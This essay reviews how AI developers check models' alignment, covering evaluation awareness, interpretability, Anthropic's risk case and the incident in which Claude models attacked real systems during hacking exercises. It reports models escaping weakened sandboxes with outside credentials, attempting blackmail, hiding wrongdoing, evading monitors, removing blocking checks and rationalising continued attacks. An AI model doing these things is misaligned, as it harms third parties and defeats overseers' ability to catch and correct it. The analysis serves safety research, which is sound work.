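Developers who audit a real model can't check their findings against a planted trait. They test the model, monitor it during training and early use, inspect some of its internals, and decide whether to release it. The best check on that decision comes later, if the model does something they should have anticipated in their assessment. One such case came in 2026, when Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability.

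### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the model writes this in its reasoning, and sometimes the recognition shows up only in its activations. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests because developers want to know how the model behaves when it takes its situation to be real.

Let s be the share of situations in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those situations, and r its rate in all others. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

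sa + (1 − s)r

Since s is probably higher in tests than in real work, the overall rates will differ even if a and r stay the same. For example, a teacher might never give a dishonest mark when it suspects a test, but do so 1 per cent of the time when it thinks its marks will train a student. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, its developers will measure a rate of 0.2 per cent. If it wrongly suspects a test in 5 per cent of its real work, the true rate there is 0.95 per cent. Over 10 million training labels, the developers would expect 20,000 dishonest marks and get 95,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make their measurement more precise without correcting this error.

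A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use, so developers do not know in which direction suspicion skews their results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers had removed its internal signs of recognising a test. But in December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would normally obey.

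In the same study, models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Such tests could therefore help a developer choose the best of several candidate teachers, even if they gave the wrong failure rate for each one.

More realistic tests help, but the improvement may not last, because newer models may recognize as artificial the tests that seemed real to earlier ones. OpenAI notes that models are getting better at spotting inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed.

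In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. However, the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

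Some of the improvement is probably real. If Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly when it suspects a test and exactly as badly as Mythos 5 when it doesn't, it would have to suspect a test in 1 − 3.1/39, or about 92 per cent, of the scenarios for suspicion to explain the whole improvement. That is possible, since a task with no honest solution is a strong hint that it is a test, but it seems high. Claude Opus 5.5 also voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and still had a rate of only 3.3 per cent.

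### What the internals added before release

If a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be distorting the results, researchers can try to suppress that suspicion inside the model and run the test again. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The researchers then repeated their automated audits and tests for harmful independent action, deception and sycophancy. They also ran a test of biology knowledge, where a change in the score might mean that the model had been hiding what it knew, or that the intervention had damaged it.

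The same uncertainty affects the tests of behaviour. If a model behaves worse after the intervention, its suspicion may have been improving its behaviour, or the researchers may have weakened something else, such as its general caution. If it behaves no worse, they may have suppressed only part of its awareness. The method is still valuable because it can expose a difference that ordinary testing would miss, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

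Anthropic also compared the internals of Opus 4.6 with those of another model, a technique called model diffing. An auditor who already trusts an older model can concentrate on what has changed, which is much less work than understanding the new model from scratch. This would suit the version of Clancy's plan in which each student becomes the next teacher. But a fault that both models share won't appear in the comparison, so the auditor needs another reason to trust the first model in the series.

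Researchers used other tools to investigate particular behaviours, including activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, the maps that circuit tracing produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder also helped explain Opus 4.6's habit of choosing even numbers against the user's request. Somebody had already noticed that habit, but a developer checking a teacher would also need to find faults that had not yet produced any strange behaviour.

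After testing, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be well aligned, with a rate of misbehaviour about as low as its predecessor's. But it also found that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking, and had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. The second finding is a problem for the assessment because monitors supply part of the evidence that a model is well behaved.

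Two months later, Anthropic completed a similar assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it released only to selected partners. It held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how researchers used white-box methods to monitor the model's activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, study the representations behind destructive actions, and examine cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. In one case, the model hid that it had seen the correct answer to a task.

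They also measured how often the model recognised a test without saying so, and tried inhibiting that recognition. In training transcripts, they looked for unspoken awareness of the grader, the program or model that scores the work. This matters for any teacher because a student that is aware of its grader may learn to write what the grader scores highly, and someone reading the student's reasoning would miss this if the student never mentions the grader.

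Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". It added that without further progress, its methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems.

That judgement seems to rest only in small part on white-box work. In *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the card, Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work on recent models. It relies more heavily on tests, monitoring, and its experience with earlier models.

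The update also explains why checking the later stages of training isn't enough. A bad habit can survive from the original training text, and Anthropic believes this is the root cause of the blackmail in its honeypots. Many examples that each look harmless can together teach a bad lesson. A model could also deliberately produce good-looking data while reasoning in a way nobody can see. Anthropic thinks the first two would probably produce scattered faults rather than a coherent plan. These may be tolerable in a model whose work people review, but a teacher would pass some of them on to every student.

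### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

A developer can reasonably decide that a model is safe to release without knowing that its values are good. In the April update, Anthropic points out that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of attempting serious sabotage, and an attempt has a 2 per cent chance of getting past the developer's defences, the risk of successful sabotage is 0.1 per cent. Better security could halve that risk without any change in the model.

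This works less well for a teacher, because security can stop a model from copying its weights to an outside computer but can't correct a dishonest mark that nobody recognises as dishonest. Anthropic lists this danger, which it describes as poisoning the training data of future models, among the ways a model might cause harm. It is a real possibility, since Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily to generate data. For Clancy's purposes, the most important evidence is therefore evidence that a model wouldn't attempt this.

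Anthropic set out that evidence in more detail in its August 2026 Risk Report. The report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model that the company had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive very unlikely. If that judgement is wrong, Anthropic thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

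Anthropic gives four reasons. One is that it trained earlier models in similar ways and never saw severe, pervasive misalignment in them. This is probably the strongest reason, because people have used those models a great deal in real work. But it becomes weaker whenever a new model is much more capable than the last, and Anthropic had already given it less weight for Mythos Preview on those grounds. A misaligned model might also behave well for many months after release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, partly because less successful attempts at the same strategy would have given it some warning.

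Anthropic has also produced misaligned models on purpose, but their behaviour wasn't subtle, and the company doubts that misalignment on that scale would arise unless somebody trained for it. In its earlier experiments, small changes to its normal training hadn't readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment. This evidence is useful because it concerns what training tends to produce and doesn't depend only on a search for faults. However, the experiments Anthropic cited in April used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview. By August the company had become less confident in this argument, after agents from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

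The next reason is that a model is very unlikely to misbehave after release in a way that never appeared during training. This is less reassuring when a teacher trains increasingly capable students.

Finally, Anthropic argues that its alignment assessment has many chances to detect faults. It believes that evaluation awareness doesn't invalidate the assessment and that it hasn't accidentally trained its models to pass. Interpretability matters most here, because suppressing a model's awareness of being evaluated is one of the few ways to test whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test. The other three reasons depend little on understanding what happens inside the model.

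Most of the argument also relies on the premise that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to undermine its oversight on purpose. If a model could hide its reasoning and actions well enough, Anthropic would learn little from a clean record in earlier use, in training and in the assessment, and the three records wouldn't be independent evidence.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each of the four reasons had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong 0.16 per cent of the time. Now suppose the premise about covert capabilities has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the three reasons that depend on it are all wrong when it is. Even if each reason still has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong overall, all four are now wrong about 2 per cent of the time, more than ten times as often.

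METR, an external organisation that tests frontier AI models, had similar reservations about Anthropic's arguments in an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had called the risk "very low but not negligible". It gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model's record over several weeks of public use.

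METR reached a similar verdict on the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised METR's verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. A reviewer can think an argument poor and still accept its conclusion because the model has a good record or isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But a developer couldn't use either reason to verify a teacher's values, and the second gets weaker as models improve.

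Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos 5.2 in November. The new model has stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic thinks they are still too weak to invalidate its case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepted that its alignment assessment now provided weaker evidence, but said its other reasons were more than enough to support the conclusion. He thinks the arguments mostly still hold if they held before. He also worries that a company that only describes what has changed since the last model may keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible, because each change looks small on its own.

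### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI's December 2026 account describes three approaches to measuring alignment: fixed evaluations, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Interpretability isn't among them, so white-box methods are evidently not one of the main ways OpenAI measures alignment. It may still use evidence from a model's internals, since it says it draws on a wider body of evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

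Fixed evaluations test for failures that OpenAI already knows about. For GPT-6.2, these included ignoring an explicit refusal of permission, concealing an obstacle from the user, and following unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare one model with the next. However, the evaluations cover only the failures somebody thought to include, and models can learn to recognise the tests.

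Watching models in real use avoids some of that artificiality. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too. An evaluation designer probably wouldn't have thought to test for that. A bad action like this doesn't necessarily reveal bad values, since the agent seems to have followed the instruction too literally.

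But monitors can miss failures, and rare ones may take a long time to appear. To compare models more directly, OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task requires tools, another language model simulates the tools' replies. A model that notices a mistake in those replies may realise that the situation isn't real, so evaluation awareness is still a problem.

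OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's login details to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These audits are severe tests of the kind that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends, so they are good at exposing failures but don't measure how often failures occur.

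All three approaches would be useful for choosing a teacher and finding its faults. But OpenAI says evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Clancy's plan to keep one frozen teacher would partly avoid this problem, because evidence about that teacher could build up over years. Its students' work would still keep changing, however.

### The models that attacked real systems

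On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner's setup had mistakenly left the models connected. Anthropic's later investigation covers four incidents, involving Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an unreleased research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

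Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 well aligned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 records that the company had also rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because the incidents had made it less certain.

At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake, because they had regularly written that the internet was a simulation. It told Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discussed. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

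Investigators tested the original explanation by removing the confusion to see whether the attack stopped. They returned each model to an earlier point in its transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and let it continue. Anthropic hasn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, so the table covers the other three.

| Model | What it concluded about its situation | What the reruns showed |
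|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that the internet was a simulation | It went on attacking until the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It decided it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped | It went on attacking in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
| Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it | It attacked significantly less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack |

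Opus 4.7's case is the closest to an honest mistake. The real company it attacked had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. The model usually behaved better when investigators gave it better evidence about authorisation. But it recognised that it was attacking a real company, and it almost never questioned whether it had permission. A person with good values would have checked, so even this case wasn't only a factual mistake.

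Confusion explains much less of what Mythos 5 did. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability q that its surroundings are real. If completing the exercise is worth B and the harm to real people would cost H, it should continue only if

B > qH

or equivalently, if q is less than B/H. A model that considers the harm 100 times worse than failing the exercise should stop once q reaches 1 per cent. Stronger evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. In several places it wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. This is how a model would behave if it considered real harm hardly worse than failing the exercise.

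A model that cared about harm but kept explaining the evidence away would also behave this way. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since bad values and bad reasoning can produce the same transcript. Anthropic's investigators tried to separate the two by showing individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence properly when it had no exercise to finish. Part of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. Still, Mythos 5 had many chances to notice that the instruction was wrong.

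The model's answers to later questions were inconsistent and don't settle the matter. It sometimes admitted that its actions might have had real consequences, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when the investigators told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This is a good reason not to verify a teacher model by asking it about its values.

The interpretability evidence was less decisive than the reruns. Anthropic found only weak signs that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified, and similarly weak signs that the research model had rationalised evidence in order to continue. The investigators had the complete transcripts, knew which moments mattered and could examine the models for as long as they liked, but they still couldn't establish from the activations what the models believed. This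 is a hard test for white-box methods, and verifying a teacher would pose a similar one.

Anthropic identifies two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other is recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when this could cause harm. Confusion about the setting clearly contributed, and Anthropic believes none of the attacks would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But the reruns suggest that much of the confusion, at least in Mythos 5, came from the model's determination to finish its task. Missed values therefore played a larger part than confusion in Mythos 5, while confusion played the larger part in Opus 4.7.

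Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. For example, Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, even though it had previously described the practice as unethical. The audits had detected these tendencies but had not shown how far the models would take them. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Prediction "on arbitrary inputs" is meant to cover untested situations like this one.

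In these incidents, each model worked alone on the exercise it had been given, and in some cases it tried to stop. Anthropic found no sign of wider goals, cooperation between agents or attempts to avoid oversight. That is consistent with its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

They are more damaging to the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. The attack by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, before the model's release, in a kind of exercise that Anthropic regularly runs to assess new models, but the company didn't find it until August. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records when it published its favourable assessment of Opus 4.6 and when METR agreed that the risk was very low. Later training may have improved the released version. But Anthropic missed the attack even though the model hadn't hidden anything, so a model's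 lack of covert capabilities offers little assurance if nobody looks in the right place.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. The AI agent doing the scan overlooked a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. That is reassuring, though four incidents are a small number on which to judge a search. A search with a 47 per cent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So even if the four were a fair sample, finding them all would rule out only detection rates below about 47 per cent. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to further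 transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block a model's actions as it works caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack. They missed it because the reasoning convinced them too that the environment was a simulation and nobody was at risk, although Mythos 5 had not set out to deceive them. These monitors do much the same job as Clancy's teacher, since both judge another model's work, and a teacher that accepted the same reasoning would have rewarded the attack.

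Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in its training. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it on a test Anthropic had kept separate, which may explain why newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

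Even the 30 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was a simulation. They may have been as reckless as Mythos 5, or they may have recognised that nobody would get hurt. To find out which, Anthropic would need a simulation that these models reliably mistook for the real world.

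## What interpretability researchers expect of their methods

People who build white-box methods have usually seen more of them fail than published papers record, so their forecasts are useful, though weaker evidence than experiments. These researchers have mostly read the same results and one another's posts, so their forecasts aren't independent. Many also have a stake in the answer through their company, their team or a rival approach.

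### How much of a network anyone has explained

Clancy posted his proposal under a debate between Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues about how much of a network researchers could explain, and how much they needed to. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, argued that existing explanations covered too little of a model's performance. They had some experience with the problem because Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps activations an explanation treats as interchangeable and measures how much of the performance survives. They also had a stake in the debate, since Redwood works mainly on AI control, which means getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to do harm.

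Researchers often measure performance by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Suppose the original network has loss L₀, removing one part raises it to L₁, and putting the explanation in that part's place gives L₂. Then

share of loss recovered = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ − L₀)

If L₀ is 2.0, L₁ is 3.0 and L₂ is 2.6, the explanation recovers 40 per cent.

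Greenblatt's benchmark was 99 per cent. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, commented that nobody reached it even for single pieces of behaviour, unless the explanation used so many components that it explained little. In a later discussion, Redwood's side said the best results explained 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain.

Even an explanation that meets a 99 per cent threshold could leave out what matters in a teacher model. If the teacher marks dishonestly once in 10,000 answers, those marks barely affect the average, so an explanation could account for none of them and still pass.

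Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that a partial explanation can be useful. This is clearly true for finding faults. Researchers who understood only how a teacher reacts to a student's name could still discover and correct a bias.

John Wentworth, commenting on the debate, wanted researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some later part of a model's calculation. Such a partial result could also help rule out faults. If a teacher model's mark depended on an essay only through five internal numbers, examiners could study those five and ignore the rest of how the model read the essay. The five numbers would have to determine the mark very precisely, and Wentworth thought this might require many nines (as in 99.999%). Shah replied that the field was already looking for results like this but that they were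 hard to find.

### Amodei's target and Nanda's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was far more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He described a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan the model, train it further to fix the problems and scan it again. He thought developers couldn't rule out such problems from behaviour alone, because asking a deceptive model about its intentions is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists.

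Anthropic's stated goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Even if Anthropic met its goal, detecting "most" problems would be more useful for improving a model than for certifying one that will teach all the others. A clean scan would also be less informative if developers had repeatedly used scans to correct the model, as with any measurement that guides training.

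He had evidence of progress, since Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and several teams had succeeded in the first blind audit. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability succeeding. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. The company has since gone public, in what Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* calls the largest IPO in history. But he sometimes puts caution ahead of sales. The same article reports that he postponed some releases and delayed training the next generation of models by at least six weeks.

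Nanda once shared the view that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in May 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he argued against it. He agreed that a sophisticated deceptive model could tell its examiners whatever they wanted to hear. But he thought people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either, because its best tools make errors and miss things even when a model isn't hiding anything. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

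Nanda led an interpretability team, so he had little to gain by talking down the field's prospects, although his argument did suit his team's change of direction. His conclusion is less damaging to the proposal because he was discussing systems far smarter than people, and Clancy's teacher could be much weaker. But the errors and omissions he described also affect today's models.

Nanda points to the difficulty of proving a negative, which bears directly on verification. Finding a circuit that made a teacher deceive people would be strong evidence against the teacher, but if researchers found none, one might still exist in a part of the model they hadn't understood. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule that out.

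In principle, developers could avoid the question by running only the part of the model they understand. The explanation would then become the teacher, and a hidden circuit in the rest of the model would have no effect. This fits Clancy's plan well, but explanations that recover 20 to 50 per cent of the performance of small parts of a model would make a very poor teacher. Even a nearly complete explanation might carry bad behaviour in the exact values of its activations, which a short label such as "fairness" doesn't describe. It might also consist of thousands of rules of thumb that each make sense but combine in ways nobody expects.

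Shlegeris agreed with most of Nanda's argument but was less hopeful about one of the alternatives, reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. He thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of watching would reason in ways people couldn't observe.

### Two teams change direction

On 1 December 2025, Lewis Smith, Nanda and six others announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team would instead try to solve specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI and measure its progress by experiment.

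Nanda explained the decision with two examples in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day. One was Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers subtracted the model's activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being in a test, then steered the model with the difference. Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been "basically fucking useless" here, and that a single subtraction had worked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the project suited interpretability researchers "despite not being mech interp", because it required skill in working with a model's internals but no explanation of them.

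His other example was his team's work on sparse autoencoders. They spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve measures such as how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and he doesn't think he learned much. They learned more by asking what the technique could do. It was good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors did better. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar account of attempts at AI lie detection.

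The team now aims to follow its curiosity for about two weeks before looking for an objective task that can confirm a finding is true and useful. This sensibly guards against self-deception, but it would probably rule out a project like Clancy's, because an attempt to understand a whole network could go years without improving any practical task, even if it would eventually succeed. In the talk, Nanda called the hope to "fully reverse engineer the model so we can say for sure there's no deception" a narrow idea of how interpretability could help.

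Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in a similar way a year later. Its main focus had been a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it has also taken up research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

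Lindsey's main reason is that "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work". This is partly because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings support Shlegeris's worry about relying on written reasoning. They also make white-box methods more valuable than they looked in 2025, even if the methods are no more reliable.

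The team also has more misbehaviour to investigate, including the attacks on real systems. Lindsey writes that such investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". Catching bad intentions in new models is still close to what Amodei wanted by 2027, so Anthropic hasn't given up that aim, but it has put less emphasis on achieving it through complete understanding.

Google DeepMind's researchers found that pursuing full understanding was producing too little, which is evidence against the method, though only from a few years of trying. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, which doesn't affect whether full understanding is possible. Both teams' changes of direction still hurt Clancy's plan, because he wanted the whole field to work on one network, and two of its leading teams are now busy with the problems of each new model.

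Other researchers still pursue the older aim of giving a full account of a model's circuits. *Reverse engineering*, a short guide to this work, names Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq among them. They hope that such an account would let people predict what the model will do in new situations and audit its alignment with high confidence. The Alignment Research Center pursues a related goal through theory.

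### The case for studying one fixed network

Amodei called the situation a race between interpretability and model intelligence. A developer that froze its teacher would end that race for one network. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 researchers split evenly across ten models and switch to new ones every year. Each model gets 100 researcher-years of study. If they all studied the same network for a decade, it would get 10,000. Their explanations would accumulate instead of going out of date, and separate teams could check one another's work.

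AI agents could supply far more labour than that. Nanda excluded this possibility from his pessimistic forecast because he didn't feel able to predict what thousands of years of expert AI research would achieve. One strategy he mentioned was inspecting every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail, which would make much more sense for a permanent teacher than for a model its developer will soon replace.

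New evidence also suggests that networks may be easier to read than most researchers thought. Researchers usually explain neurons that respond to unrelated things by superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If that is right, they have to untangle the concepts before they can study them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A developer might therefore be able to choose a teacher's design partly to make the model easy to read, then have researchers and AI agents examine its neurons directly.

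The evidence for language models is more preliminary. *I Can See Everything*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Mowshowitz considers the work important but says it doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved. He also quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers called the work "fine" and that the wildest praise came from people at OpenAI who don't work in the field.

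Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that benefits from good news about the field. But according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he once left interpretability pessimistic about its future, so he has at least changed his mind. He calls his claim a working hypothesis.

### The case against

If 90 per cent of a million neurons each had one clear job, the other 100,000 would not. Even a complete set of labels would only describe the neurons one by one, but the mark a teacher model gives depends on many neurons acting together, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs.

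More labour also won't help if researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. In the comments on the 2023 debate, Bushnaq gave the example of a network that draws animals. Its first half turns the word "giraffe" into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws from those numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might well find a giraffe feature, although that half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if it had never seen one in training, and researchers with a perfect catalogue of its animal features wouldn't have predicted that.

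People examining a teacher model could make the same mistake by cataloguing the kinds of answer it already knows, when they need to predict how it will mark new ones. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that sparse autoencoders should suit language models better than the drawing network, because a language model does a huge number of different tasks but only about one at a time. That is a fair defence of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't guarantee that the features they find are the ones a particular teacher uses when it marks.

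A large, concentrated effort would also produce many false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If researchers tested a million features of a teacher, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false positive on each test, they could expect up to about 1,000 false discoveries.

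Researchers can guard against false findings by running the same analysis on a randomised network. By 2023, Sam Marks and two collaborators had tried this with a sparse autoencoder on a small language model. After they randomised the model's weights, the autoencoder's features looked much worse, and most matched no obvious pattern in the text. A field that studied only one teacher would have the resources to run many such controls, so false findings would make verifying the teacher's values more work without ruling it out.

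Time is a harder problem. If Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years is about right even for a single network, a teacher frozen at the end of 2026 would be ready between 2031 and 2036. By then it would have to judge students many generations ahead of it. Nanda pointed out that researchers could properly study evaluation awareness only once models became capable enough to show it. Researchers who spent a decade on an old network would have less chance to learn from new ones.

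Researchers may also never be able to interpret some parts of the network. Chris Olah, who pioneered mechanistic interpretability and helped found Anthropic, has said that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata's results are a reason to think this is too pessimistic, but they don't yet show that the methods that work on the easy parts will also work on the hardest ones.

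Concentrating on one network would probably produce a much fuller account of it. But this would improve the odds of verifying the teacher's values only if the remaining parts are unexplained mainly because nobody has had time to study them. Researchers could test this cheaply by freezing a small model and having successive teams predict its behaviour on new kinds of input. Clancy's plan would look much more promising if the errors kept falling as the teams did more work. If they levelled off early, a larger effort on a larger network would probably stall too.
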